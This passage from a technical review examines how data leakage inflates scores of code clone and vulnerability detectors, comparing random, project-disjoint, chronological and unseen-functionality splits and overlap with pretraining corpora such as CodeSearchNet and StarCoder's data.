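A general-purpose language model can judge whether two pieces of code are clones without any training on labelled pairs. Kitsios and colleagues prompted three such models with a definition of a clone, one example each of a clone pair and a non-clone pair, and the pair to judge. The examples came from the same functionality as the test pair when testing familiar functionalities, and from a different one when testing unseen functionalities. The models' pretraining data may well have included similar code, so "unseen" here means only that the prompt contained no labelled pair for the test functionality.

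The scores are F1 on 404 pairs from the balanced BigCloneBench sample. The last column is for a contrastive prompt, in which the clone example and the non-clone example share one function to highlight what distinguishes a clone from a non-clone.

| Model | Same functionality in the prompt | Another functionality | Another functionality, contrastive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
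| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The average drop is 3 points, compared with 31 points for the trained detectors. With only 404 pairs, a drop of 2 points could easily be due to chance, and Llama's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.68 when the examples came from another functionality. A small drop is plausible because two examples teach a model much less about a functionality than thousands of training pairs do. The contrastive prompt raised F1 significantly for Llama and GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek.

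Most of the models' scores on BigCloneBench are below the 0.67 that always answering yes would get, but their accuracy on unseen functionalities was 63% to 68%, well above the 50% or so that most of the trained detectors managed across datasets. On OJClone, the same three models had F1 scores between 95% and 99% with either kind of prompt. BigCloneBench's disputed labels probably explain much of the difference between the two datasets' scores, though Kitsios and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorised OJClone solutions. All three models are well behind current ones, so these scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

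### Newer tests from 2026

Heinze fine-tuned or trained five neural detectors on the CodeXGLUE version of BigCloneBench, where they reached F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95. When he tested them on four other Java datasets without further training, their mean F1 dropped from 0.94 to 0.53. The paper reports this as a 41% drop, but the absolute drop is 0.41, which is 44% of the original score.

| Test set | Source of the pairs | F1 of always answering yes | F1 of the five neural detectors |
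|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticCloneBench | Stack Overflow answers | 0.67 | 0.41–0.63 |
| ProjectCodeNet | Contest solutions | 0.67 | 0.28–0.64 |
| FEMPD | Open-source methods that passed each other's tests | 0.76 | 0.50–0.76 |
| SeSaMe | Methods from large production projects, rated by people | 0.19 | 0.16–0.57 |

The pretrained detectors scored lowest on SeSaMe, which contains real production code with careful labels. Heinze found this striking, but only 66 of SeSaMe's 612 pairs are clones, which lowers every detector's F1. Compared with a baseline that labels every pair a clone, the detectors did best on SeSaMe. Four of the five beat the baseline there, two of them by more than 35 points. On the other three datasets, only CodeBERT reached the baseline, on FEMPD, by labelling nearly every pair a clone.

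On SemanticCloneBench, UniXcoder scored lower than a detector that always answers yes, but most of the clones it reported were real. Its precision was 0.78 and its recall was 0.53. Across detectors and datasets, recall ranged from 0.11 to 0.97. *ASTRO* (2022), a paper on another clone detector, described recall on code from other domains as close to zero, but most of these results were better than that.

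Heinze also found that CodeBERT lost precision on new code, while Sonnekalb and colleagues had found that it lost recall. The share of true pairs in the test sets explains the difference in precision, but not the difference in recall. Precision can fall only slightly when almost all the pairs are true, but it can fall to about 50% in a balanced test set.

The comparison with older tools is the most damaging result for neural detectors. NiCad normalises the text of two fragments and measures how much they have in common, without any training. On BigCloneBench its F1 was 0.01, while the neural detectors scored at least 0.93. But when Heinze compared the tools across all thresholds, NiCad separated clones from non-clones better than the neural detectors on every new dataset except FEMPD. At its usual threshold, NiCad still misses nearly all semantic clones, with a recall of 0.02 on SemanticCloneBench,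 so catching more of them would require a looser threshold and produce more false alarms.

Marchezan and colleagues obtained higher scores by training CodeBERT only on true clone pairs. Their method moves the vectors of two clones closer together while keeping the vectors as a whole spread out, which prevents the model from giving every function the same vector. On Kamino, its F1 was 0.93 and its MCC was 0.85, compared with 0.87 and 0.75 for Kitsios and colleagues' contrastive CodeBERT.

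Kamino was not split by functionality. The evidence offered that its training and test tasks are mostly distinct is that the task descriptions have an average similarity of only 0.16. That average would be low even if every test task also occurred in training, since most tasks in a large collection are unlike each other. Checking for overlap would require finding the most similar training task for each test task.

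Their test across datasets is more convincing. They trained the model on Kamino's Python code and tested it on GPTCloneBench, which contains pairs that language models wrote from Stack Overflow code. At the best threshold for each language, F1 was 0.925 for C# and slightly above 0.7 for C, where the MCC was about 0.6. A user with no labelled test pairs couldn't know these thresholds in advance. Code that language models wrote may also be more uniform than code by different people. Still, an MCC of 0.6 in a new language is far above the near-zero values in Choi and colleagues' experiments, so detectors' failure on new functionalities is evidently not inevitable.

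### Is shared functionality a form of leakage?

Liu and colleagues call the overlap a "functionality leak" and consider it a serious flaw in earlier evaluations, because software contains a practically unlimited number of functionalities and nobody can label training pairs for all of them. Kitsios and colleagues call detection of familiar functionalities "meaningful" but argue that most real applications involve new ones.

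They support this with two kinds of evidence. The first is a calculation from earlier studies, which found that clones make up 7% to 23% of software systems and that blocks of code longer than about seven lines are mostly unique. They conclude that these clones must cover far more functionalities than the 10 to 104 in a typical training set. This argument is weak in one step, because the study of uniqueness compared text, and two blocks with different text can do the same job. Still, 104 student exercises are unlikely to cover what professional software does.

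They also looked for published applications of clone detection and found three:

- One team searched 13,000 Java projects for frequently copied functionalities that deserved a library of their own. It found 56, such as sorting a table on the screen.
- Another studied a telecommunications company that could use a clone detector to stop developers from adding new clones.
- Microsoft searched its code for copies of a function in which developers had just discovered a security flaw.

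In all three cases, the detector has to work on functionalities that nobody could have listed beforehand. Three papers are a small sample, however, and at least the first and third used tools for textually similar clones. The papers show that developers need to find clones of new functionalities, but provide less evidence of how often those clones are semantic.

The opposing argument is that training and test sets can legitimately share functionalities when users know what they are looking for. Suppose a company wants to replace every home-made file-copying function with one library call. It can label examples of file copying in its own code, train a detector on them and use it to find the rest. The detector is then trained on the functionality it has to find, just as it is in the test.

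A detector can also learn an unseen functionality from a moderate number of labelled pairs. Liu and colleagues trained ASTNN on their first group of problems, then added labelled pairs from the third group, choosing those for which its predictions were least certain. They used existing labels to simulate a human labeller. After about 3,600 labels, ASTNN matched a detector trained on 30,000 labelled pairs from the third group. Arshad and colleagues likewise improved CodeBERT's recall by 22% on SemanticCloneBench and 30% on the Android data by fine-tuning it on each.

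A score from a random split of BigCloneBench can mislead even these users. For the score to apply, their list of functionalities has to match the one in the test. Their code will also contain many pairs from outside the list, and implementations that look unlike the training examples. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar implementations by rewriting functions without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables and converting loops. Applying all 51 of their rewriting rules lowered F1 by at least 10 points in 21 of the 25 combinations of detector and dataset that had scored above 90%, although the functionalities were still familiar. A company with a fixed list might do better with a classifier that assigns each function to a task, since these detectors seem to learn that anyway.

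If a detector is supposed to find semantic clones in any software, testing it on functionalities it saw in training is leakage. In the best-controlled estimates, this overlap raises F1 by 48 to 54 points for two detectors on OJClone and by 9 to 26 points for three detectors on the balanced BigCloneBench sample. The estimates vary widely because the datasets have different shares of clones and the detectors trained on different numbers of functionalities, so neither estimate is a standard correction for other published scores.

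## Shared projects, shared commits and training on the future

Functions in vulnerability datasets come in related groups, even though these datasets have no list of functionalities like the one behind BigCloneBench. Functions from one project use the same names and library calls, and functions changed in one commit often receive the same repair. A dataset can also contain older and newer versions of the same code. A random split spreads these groups across the training and test sets, so a detector can learn from functions closely related to those in the test set even after researchers have removed every copy.

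### What functions from one project share

Most large projects have their own conventions. FFmpeg's functions, for example, are full of calls to its own memory routines, such as `av_free` and `av_mallocz`. A detector trained on FFmpeg can learn that callers of a certain routine often omit a check. This helps it find flaws elsewhere in FFmpeg, but not in projects without that routine.

A detector can also exploit the share of functions labelled vulnerable, which differs between projects. Suppose a test set has 100 functions from project A, 80 of them labelled vulnerable, and 100 from project B, 5 of them labelled vulnerable. A detector that recognises each project by the names in its code, then classifies every function in A as vulnerable and every function in B as safe, has 80 true positives, 20 false positives and 5 false negatives. Its F1 is 160/185 = 0.86, compared with 0.60 for classifying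 every function as vulnerable. The detector uses no information about the flaws themselves, so it would have no basis for classifying functions from a third project.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026) found both conditions for this shortcut in 88,687 C and C++ commits. The share of commits that fix a vulnerability varied considerably between projects. When they plotted CodeBERT's vectors, commits from the same project lay close together, both before and after fine-tuning. Information about the project was therefore available to CodeBERT, though the plot doesn't prove that the model used it to choose its answers.

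### Several repairs in one commit

Developers who find a flaw in one function often find it in several others and fix them all at once. Ding and colleagues cite QEMU commit 902b27d, which fixed one CVE in several functions in the same way. A random split had spread these functions across the training, validation and test sets. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) uses the same commit to illustrate the problem.

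The functions in such a commit need not be copies of each other, so a search for duplicates can miss them. But training on one of them exposes a detector to the missing check, the calls around it and the correct label. When one of these functions is in the test set, a random split will usually put at least one of the others in the training set, as it does with copies. In real use, none of them would be labelled yet, because their labels all come from the commit that repairs the flaw.

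One simple remedy for leakage through shared commits is to keep all samples from a commit in the same set, as Ding and colleagues do. Another is to keep only one function from each commit, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Graph Is the Verifier*. Their detector, VulAgentRL, supplements a function's text by querying a graph of the project's code for the function's callers, the functions it calls and the path its data takes. These queries can return much of the same surrounding code for two functions repaired together, so the detector's inputs for them may be more similar than the functions' own text.

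The effect of shared commits alone is hard to gauge because neither team compared scores with and without its remedy. It is probably small in PrimeVul, where 6,968 vulnerable functions come from 6,827 commits, so nearly every commit contributes just one. This is because one of PrimeVul's two labelling rules accepts a function as vulnerable only if the commit changed no other function. Keeping each PrimeVul commit within one set therefore mainly keeps a vulnerable function with its repaired version and its unchanged neighbours. The effect could be much larger in datasets that label every changed function as vulnerable, such as Devign and Big-Vul.

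### Training on later code

A random split also ignores dates, so a detector can be trained on code from 2022 and tested on code from 2018. Ding and colleagues call this "time travel". Suppose a project replaces an unsafe copying routine with a safe one in 2020. A detector trained on the later code can learn that the old routine marks vulnerable functions, then flag functions from 2018 that contain it, using information that nobody had in 2018.

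At worst, the training set contains the repaired version of a function whose vulnerable version is in the test set. This may not raise the score, because the two versions are almost identical but have opposite labels. A model that has memorised the repaired version as harmless may classify the vulnerable one as harmless too. The overlap helps only if the model has learned that the check added in the repair is what makes the function safe. Ding and colleagues count every such case as leakage because the training code was written after the test code, but under the definition used here, only cases that raise the score are leakage.

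Ding and colleagues sorted PrimeVul's samples by commit date so that models would not train on commits later than those in the test set. The oldest 80% of samples became the training set, the next 10% the validation set and the most recent 10% the test set.

| PrimeVul set | Vulnerable functions | Benign functions | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (oldest 80%) | 5,574 | 178,853 | 3.0% |
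| Validation (next 10%) | 699 | 24,731 | 2.7% |
| Test (newest 10%) | 695 | 25,216 | 2.7% |

This split does not separate projects, so a project with a long history can appear in all three sets.

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five models on each dataset. The models had F1 scores between 63% and 68% when trained and tested on Big-Vul, but only 18% to 21% when trained and tested on PrimeVul. This drop of 42 to 50 points can't be attributed to the chronological split alone, because PrimeVul also has more accurate labels, fewer duplicates and about half Big-Vul's share of vulnerable functions. Ding and colleagues don't report results for a random split of PrimeVul, which would have shown how much the dates matter.

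Sorting code by date also doesn't recreate what people knew at the time. A function considered harmless in 2019 may turn out to be vulnerable in 2021. Anyone training a detector in 2020 would have labeled it harmless, but a dataset built today labels it vulnerable. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) addresses this by pairing each training set with two test sets, one retrospective and one forward-looking. PrimeVul's vulnerable labels avoid most of the problem because each sample carries the date of its repair, and by then the developers knew about the flaw.

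### Five splits of one Java dataset

Comparing several splits of the same dataset avoids many of the differences between Big-Vul and PrimeVul. Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, provide such a comparison for 30,637 Java methods from more than 700 projects. Of these, 5,281 are vulnerable, 4,964 are repaired versions and 20,392 are other harmless methods. The benchmark comes with an audit of possible pretraining overlap and with five ready-made splits:

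- The random split ignores where a method comes from.
- The project-disjoint split puts each project entirely in training or entirely in the test set.
- The chronological split trains on flaws published before 2023 and tests on flaws published from July 2023 onwards.
- The deduplicated split removes near-duplicates first.
- The unseen-family split withholds whole families of weakness, such as all cross-site scripting flaws, from training. The families come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of kinds of flaw.

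Szolnoki and Antal fine-tuned four models and report these F1 scores:

| Model | Random | Project-disjoint | Chronological | Unseen weakness family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 | 0.345 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 | 0.159 |
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 | not reported |

UniXcoder lost 15 points when the test projects were new, 27 points when the test flaws were more recent and 10 points when the kind of weakness was new. All the scores are low to begin with. About 17% of the methods are vulnerable, and labelling every method vulnerable would give an F1 of about 0.29 on a test set with that share. UniXcoder's F1 of 0.298 on new projects is no better, although its MCC of 0.215 shows that it did better than chance.

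CodeBERT's zeros mostly reflect the choice of threshold. The detector estimates the probability that each method is vulnerable and flags the method if the probability is at least 0.5. On the new projects, it flagged none of the vulnerable methods. With no true positives, F1 is zero however well the detector ranks the methods. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) measures how well the detector ranks methods from most to least suspicious, without a fixed threshold, by averaging precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking scores about the share of vulnerable methods, here roughly 0.17. CodeBERT scored 0.347 and UniXcoder 0.346, so they ranked the methods about equally well. With a lower threshold, CodeBERT's F1 would probably have been close to UniXcoder's.

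Szolnoki and Antal suggest that CodeBERT's probabilities were so low because the new projects use Java interfaces that rarely appear in its pretraining data. That seems doubtful, because GraphCodeBERT was pretrained on largely the same data and still reached 0.256. DeepSeek-Coder's 0.062 is probably a threshold effect too, since its PR-AUC of 0.310 is only slightly below the others. Szolnoki and Antal give PR-AUC for the project-disjoint split but not for the random one, so it isn't clear how much the rankings themselves deteriorated.

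This affects their main claim, that their results on Java reproduce the gap of 15 to 40 points they attribute to Chakraborty and colleagues' study of C and C++. The large drops in their table come from the two models with the threshold problem. The other two lost 9 and 15 points, at or below the bottom of that range.

Near-copies do not seem to explain the gap. The deduplicated split removes a method if its Jaccard similarity with another is at least 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct elements, such as tokens, that two methods share, divided by the number of distinct elements across both. Szolnoki and Antal report that the deduplicated split is equivalent to the random one at this threshold, so something looser than near-identical text must help a detector on familiar projects.

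But the equivalence is a little suspicious. The dataset contains 4,964 repaired methods, most of which are presumably very similar to their vulnerable versions. A filter at 0.8 should have removed many of them unless it was designed to keep patch pairs, and Szolnoki and Antal don't say whether it was.

Differences in label rates probably don't explain the project gap either. For each vulnerable method, Szolnoki and Antal aimed to draw three harmless methods from the same file, two from the same project and one from a random project. The share of vulnerable methods should therefore vary less between projects than in most datasets. Names, interfaces and coding habits shared within a project are more plausible causes.

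The chronological results are harder to interpret. The chronological test set has 12,139 methods, about 40% of the dataset, while the project-disjoint one has 4,167. A larger test set leaves less data for training, which alone could lower the scores. DeepSeek-Coder's F1 also barely changed, from 0.341 on the random split to 0.335 on the chronological one, and it moved from the lowest score to the highest because the other models' scores fell. If training on the future gave models a large and general advantage, DeepSeek-Coder's score should have fallen more.

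### From FFmpeg to QEMU

Devign contains only two projects, so a random split always puts code from both in the training set. In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, Chiu (2026) compared a random split with one that trains on FFmpeg and tests on QEMU. The classifier was logistic regression rather than a neural network, and its input was token frequencies, five code metrics such as the number of lines and parameters, or both.

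| Input | F1, random split | F1, FFmpeg to QEMU | PR-AUC, random split | PR-AUC, FFmpeg to QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five measurements | 0.616 | 0.418 | 0.638 | 0.434 |
| Single tokens | 0.611 | 0.436 | 0.634 | 0.423 |
| Measurements, tokens and token pairs | 0.619 | 0.398 | 0.642 | 0.436 |

The share of vulnerable functions was 45.6% in the random test set and 42.6% in QEMU. Labelling every function vulnerable would give F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.60, and the classifier scored below this baseline even on the random split. PR-AUC is more informative. On the random split it was well above the 0.456 expected from a random ranking, but on QEMU it was 0.436, compared with 0.426 for a random ranking. What the classifier had learned from FFmpeg therefore barely helped it identify vulnerable functions in QEMU.

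Shared names can't be the only reason for the drop, because the version with five measurements used no names and its PR-AUC fell just as far. The relation between a function's size or complexity and its label must differ between the two projects, possibly because their commits were labelled differently. The training set was also smaller, with 9,769 functions instead of 21,854.

Chiu tried to measure directly how much names matter by replacing every name in the test functions with the same placeholder. On the random split, PR-AUC fell by 0.108 for single tokens, which Chiu takes as a sign that the classifier relied on names. But it also fell by 0.088 for the five measurements, which shouldn't depend on names. The replacement must have changed something else, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of names.

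Results on project-disjoint tests can still vary between datasets. Li and colleagues split PrimeVul by repository, and after filtering they had 1,122 functions from 275 repositories. VulAgentRL classified 63.3% of the test functions correctly, and both halves of 37.8% of the patch pairs. On 648 functions from 217 repositories in another collection, TitanVul, the figures were 57.0% and 30.2%. Neither test shared a repository with the training data, so the difference must have other causes. Li and colleagues did not test a random split, so their results don't show how much project overlap would have raised the scores.

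### Security patches and the trouble with dates

The largest comparison of splits comes from a related task, security patch detection. Developers often publish the fix for a vulnerability before anyone issues a warning about it, and a security patch detector tries to identify such fixes among ordinary commits. Its input is the code change, usually with the commit message. Loose and colleagues merged 20 datasets for this task and trained 270 models. They compared splits on the merged data's 88,687 C and C++ commits, 32% of which fix a vulnerability.

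For the project-disjoint split, they also kept each project on the same side as its forks and other related repositories. They ran the random and project-disjoint splits three times each and averaged the F1 scores.

| Model | Input | Random | Project-disjoint | Chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Message and code | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| CodeBERT | Message only | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
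| CodeBERT | Code only | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| CodeT5-Large | Code only | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | Code only | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

CodeBERT scored almost as well when given only the commit message as when given the whole commit. This result is partly circular, because the security patches in several source datasets had been found by searching commit messages for keywords.

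For models that saw only code, splitting the data by project instead of at random lowered F1 by 16% to 28%, or 10 to 18 points. CodeBERT scored 0.53 on new projects, only 5 points above the 0.48 that always answering yes would give at this share of positives. When Loose and colleagues limited false alarms to 0.5% of harmless commits, CodeBERT missed 85% of the security patches on the random split and 99% on the project-disjoint one. The word-frequency model, which has no pretraining and ignores word order, lost 15 points, so much of the project-specific information must be in the vocabulary.

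The chronological split lowered the scores further, with CodeBERT's F1 on full commits falling from 0.88 to 0.58. To test whether training on future commits explained the 30-point difference, Loose and colleagues sorted the commits from oldest to newest and used a moving window. At each position, they trained a new CodeBERT on one fifth of the dataset, validated it on the next fifth and tested it on the fifth after that, using only code changes as input. They then moved the window forward by 5% of the dataset and repeated the process.

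F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.29 as the window moved forward, even though every window trained on the past, tested on the future and used the same amount of data. This suggests that chronological order was not the main cause of the low scores, because it should have kept F1 similarly low in every window. Over the same period, a growing share of the test commits came from projects absent from training, and a shrinking share were security patches. The source datasets covered different projects over different periods, so moving the date also changed the mix of projects.

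Loose and colleagues conclude that the chronological scores depend mainly on the composition of the dataset, rather than on a real change in code over time. The best window supports this conclusion. Its F1 of 0.62 is close to the random split's 0.64, even though the random split had three times as much training data and could train on later code. The comparison isn't perfect, because early test periods also contained more security patches, which raises F1. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a chronological drop in a merged dataset as the size of the time leakage.

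### Newer flaws and different kinds of flaw

Another way to test on the future is to collect flaws that became public after the training data was collected. Lu and Lagaisse (2025) did this in *From Lab to Reality* with VentiVul, a dataset first published in December 2025 and since enlarged. It covers 200 CVEs from Linux and Chromium, all disclosed from May 2025 onwards. To imitate a scan of whole files, they included every function they could extract from the affected files, which gave 13,326 functions, 263 of them vulnerable.

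Two detectors, LineVul and the graph-based ReVeal, each trained on four older datasets, had F1 scores between 3.5% and 8.7% on VentiVul. Only 2% of VentiVul's functions are vulnerable, so labelling every function vulnerable would give an F1 of 3.9%, and only the versions trained on Big-Vul were clearly above that. LineVul trained on Big-Vul scored 91.0% on Big-Vul itself but 6.9% on VentiVul.

The rarity of vulnerable functions explains very little of this 84-point drop. If LineVul had kept the recall and false positive rate that its Big-Vul scores imply, its F1 on VentiVul would have been about 89%. Instead, its recall fell from 86% to 35%, and it flagged about 18% of the harmless functions.

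Time leakage is only one possible cause. LineVul's score on Big-Vul seems to depend heavily on the spaces at the beginning and end of lines, and a newly collected dataset may not contain that pattern. Lu and Lagaisse acknowledge that their comparisons between datasets can't separate the effects of labels, class balance, projects and collection methods. They also tested four language models, two of them specialised in code, without fine-tuning them on any of the older datasets. Their F1 scores were no higher than 5.4%, counting unreadable answers as errors, though the models were small and are now outdated. VentiVul is evidently hard for a model that judges one function at a time, whether or not leakage helped that model on older datasets.

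For detectors trained on Big-Vul, VentiVul is also not a test on new projects, because Big-Vul already contains code from Linux and Chromium. After training on Big-Vul, LineVul flagged at least one vulnerable function for 76% of the Chromium CVEs and for none of the Linux ones, so its predictions apparently still depended on the project.

A chronological split can also change the mix of flaws in the test set. *Two Views, One Fix* (Frontzkowski, Iannone and Scandariato, 2026) found that the shares of most weakness types in PrimeVul differ between training and test data. Writing past the end of a buffer (CWE-787) makes up less than 7% of the training set and more than 16% of the test set. Improper handling of exceptional conditions (CWE-703) rises from less than 4% to more than 10%. A detector may do worse on such a test simply because it was trained on fewer examples of the flaws that have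 become common.

Random splits don't entirely solve this problem. They keep the proportions of common weaknesses roughly the same in the training and test sets, but *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* points out that a rare type may land almost entirely in the training set by chance. The test set then has too few samples of that type to measure reliably how well a detector finds it. The paper therefore uses a split that preserves the distribution of weakness types in the test data.

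Frontzkowski and colleagues also provide a useful control for difficulty, though they study repair rather than detection. They trained their model, GraphT5, separately on three datasets and counted how often it reproduced the developer's repair exactly. They also gave the same test functions to two general language models without fine-tuning.

| Model | Big-Vul and CVEfixes | ICVul | PrimeVul, chronological |
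|---|---|---|---|
| GraphT5, trained on each dataset | 23.1% | 19.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 5.3% | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not fine-tuned | 8.0% | 4.9% | 9.1% |

Of the three models, only the trained one did worse on PrimeVul. If the test functions had just been harder to repair, the other two should have done worse as well. What the trained model learned from the training set helped it much less on PrimeVul, either because fewer test functions were related to the training functions or because the weaknesses had changed, but these results don't show which.

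### Which split fits which use

Each split withholds something different, so the right choice depends on what the detector's users will have when they train it.

| Split | What training can still share with the test | Use it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Projects, commits and later code | Filling in missing labels in a partly labelled collection |
| Chronological, commits kept whole | Older code from the same projects | A tool retrained on its owner's code |
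| Project-disjoint | Later code from other projects | A tool for customers whose code was not in training |
| Project-disjoint and chronological | Older code from other projects | The same tool, judged on flaws found after its release |
| Unseen weakness family | Other kinds of flaw in the same projects | A search for kinds of flaw that nobody has labelled |

A project-disjoint split can still leak data between training and test sets, because related projects such as FFmpeg and Libav share code. Researchers therefore need to group related repositories, as Loose and colleagues did.

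Szolnoki and Antal recommend the project-disjoint split as the default for headline scores, which makes sense for a general-purpose tool. It is too strict for a company that trains a detector on its own repositories and runs it on next month's changes, because those changes will contain the same routines, names and habits. If the detector has learned that developers often misuse a certain internal routine, it will find real flaws that way, but a test that withholds the whole project would not measure this benefit. Some of the 15 points that UniXcoder lost on new Java projects may have come from knowledge of this kind.

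The company should instead train on everything up to a certain date, using the labels known on that date, and test on later commits to the same repositories. The results of the moving-window experiment apply less here than to merged research datasets, because the shifts that Loose and colleagues found arose from different projects entering the data at different times. A company can keep the same repositories in every period and check whether the share of vulnerable functions stays steady.

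## Test code already seen in pretraining

A company can sort its own commits by date to keep later code out of the data it uses to fine-tune a detector, but it can't control the pretraining corpus, which the model's developer assembled beforehand, mostly from public code and text. Research benchmarks have the same problem. PrimeVul's splits by date keep later commits out of the fine-tuning set only, though *AEGIS* credits the benchmark with "chronological splits that prevent data leakage". PrimeVul has been public since 2024, so a model with a later training cutoff (the date its developer stopped collecting data) may have been pretrained on the test functions, their repairs and the public reports about them.

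### Code, labels and descriptions

The corpus can contain three kinds of material about a test function:

- It may contain the code. A project's repository includes its functions, but usually nothing there marks a function as vulnerable.
- It may contain the label, if someone has uploaded a copy of the benchmark together with its answers.
- It may contain a description from which the label follows, such as a CVE entry that names the function and the missing check.

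Code alone can still hint at the label. If the corpus has only the repaired version of a function, the model may assign a slightly lower probability to the version without the added check, which suggests that version is vulnerable. The hint is weaker for clones, because the label belongs to a pair and neither function reveals it. But a description can reveal the label if, for example, both files name the same contest problem, since they are then solutions to the same task.

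Whether this overlap counts as leakage depends on how the model will be used. Someone who searches old open-source projects for undiscovered flaws will run the model on code from its pretraining corpus, so a test for that use may fairly include such code. But the corpus would not contain labels or descriptions of those flaws, because nobody has published a report on them.

*OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on a vulnerability finder, says the training data of modern code models probably include Juliet, the OWASP Benchmark and many published CVE examples. The OWASP Benchmark consists of 2,740 small, labelled Java programs with numbered file names. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, checked for memorised labels by giving models only the file name. The models did no better than chance, so they could not recall the labels from file names. They might still recognise a program from its code,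 which this check did not test.

### Overlap with CodeSearchNet

In *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models*, Hernández López, Chen and colleagues (2024) used Allamanis's duplicate finder to compare the Java and Python parts of CodeSearchNet with five fine-tuning datasets. CodeSearchNet is a public collection of 6.4 million code snippets used to pretrain CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5. In three of the fine-tuning datasets, between 13% and 23% of the samples had a near-duplicate in CodeSearchNet. The share was below 5% for the CodeXGLUE version of BigCloneBench, which has about 9,000 distinct functions. They did not examine any vulnerability dataset.

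To measure the effect on scores, they pretrained small models from scratch on two corpora of about 129,000 snippets each. The corpora shared 100,000 snippets, and the remaining 29,000 overlapped with the fine-tuning datasets in only one of them. They fine-tuned both models in the same way, ten times each, and compared them only on the test samples that the model trained on the overlapping corpus had seen in pretraining. Because both models were tested on the same samples, the samples' difficulty can't explain a gap in scores.

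Each cell below shows the score with the overlap, then the score without it. BLEU measures how closely an output matches the wording of the reference answer, and MRR measures how high the correct snippet ranks in a search. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Metric | All parameters fine-tuned | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Java to C# | BLEU | 87.6 / 87.4 | 83.2 / 82.3 | 70.0 / 58.8 |
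| Summarising Python | BLEU | 19.2 / 19.1 | 17.8 / 17.0 | 17.2 / 16.0 |
| Summarising Java | BLEU | 18.8 / 17.6 | 14.6 / 13.9 | 14.1 / 13.2 |
| Searching Python code | MRR | 79.0 / 78.3 | 77.8 / 76.6 | 75.1 / 73.9 |

With full fine-tuning, the gap was at most 1.3 points and was statistically significant only for Java summaries and code search. LoRA and prefix tuning leave the pretrained parameters unchanged and train a small number of added ones. With these methods, every gap was significant, and the translation gap reached 11 points. Full fine-tuning probably overwrites some of what the model memorised.

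Hernández López and colleagues could not retrain CodeBERT and related models without CodeSearchNet, so they looked for indirect evidence of leakage. In their own experiment, freezing more layers during fine-tuning widened the performance gap between test samples that overlapped with the pretraining data and those that did not, but only for the model pretrained on the overlapping samples. The gap also widened for CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder on code search.

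This kind of leakage can explain very little of these models' F1 on BigCloneBench. If 5% of the functions have a copy in CodeSearchNet, about 10% of random pairs contain at least one of them, and the copy doesn't show whether the pair is a clone. The experiment also exaggerates exposure, because the overlap made up 22% of the pretraining data and the models went through it 20 times. Nobody measured the effect on clone detection directly, since Hernández López and colleagues left BigCloneBench out of this part of the study for its low overlap.

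### Overlap with StarCoder's corpus

Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, searched a much larger corpus. StarCoder, an open code model from 2023, has public pretraining data, of which they used 46 million files in Python, Java, C and C++. They compared these with 83 benchmarks, which required about 1.7 trillion comparisons. To make that feasible, they used a method called MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing:

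1. They broke each benchmark sample and each file into sequences of two tokens.
2. They reduced each set of sequences to a short list of hashes, chosen so that similar sets tend to produce the same hashes.
3. They compared in full only those pairs whose lists agreed in at least one section.
4. They flagged a pair if its Jaccard similarity was above 0.7.

This produced 6,691 pairs. Two people judged each pair independently, a third settled disagreements, and 1,950 pairs turned out to be real duplicates.

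| Benchmark | Task | Samples | Samples with a duplicate in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCloneBench | Clone detection | 912 | 508 (55.7%) |
| Devign | Vulnerability detection | about 2,730 | 7 (0.3%) |
| D2A | Vulnerability detection | about 4,600 | 4 (0.1%) |
| VulnPatchPairs | Vulnerability detection | 100 | 0 |
| Big-Vul and CVEfixes | Vulnerability repair | about 1,930 | 14 (0.7%) |

The 55.7% for BigCloneBench and the figure of under 5% for CodeSearchNet come from different corpora and different samples of functions, so they may not conflict. Almost all of the BigCloneBench overlap, 504 samples, comes from a single repository, one user's copy of the search engine Elasticsearch. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Elasticsearch was among the 25,000 projects behind BigCloneBench, but it would be odd for one project out of 25,000 to supply more than half of the samples. The repository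 may instead contain files from the benchmark itself, though possibly only the functions and not the labels of the pairs.

The low figures for vulnerability data are weak evidence against leakage, for two reasons. First, the corpus consists of whole files. If a test function with 60 distinct two-token sequences appears unchanged in a file with 1,000, their Jaccard similarity is 60/1,000 = 0.06, far below the threshold of 0.7, so the search would miss it. Second, StarCoder's corpus contains only code under permissive licences. Devign's two projects, QEMU and FFmpeg, mostly use the stricter GPL and LGPL, so a corpus that allows those licences could contain far more of Devign.

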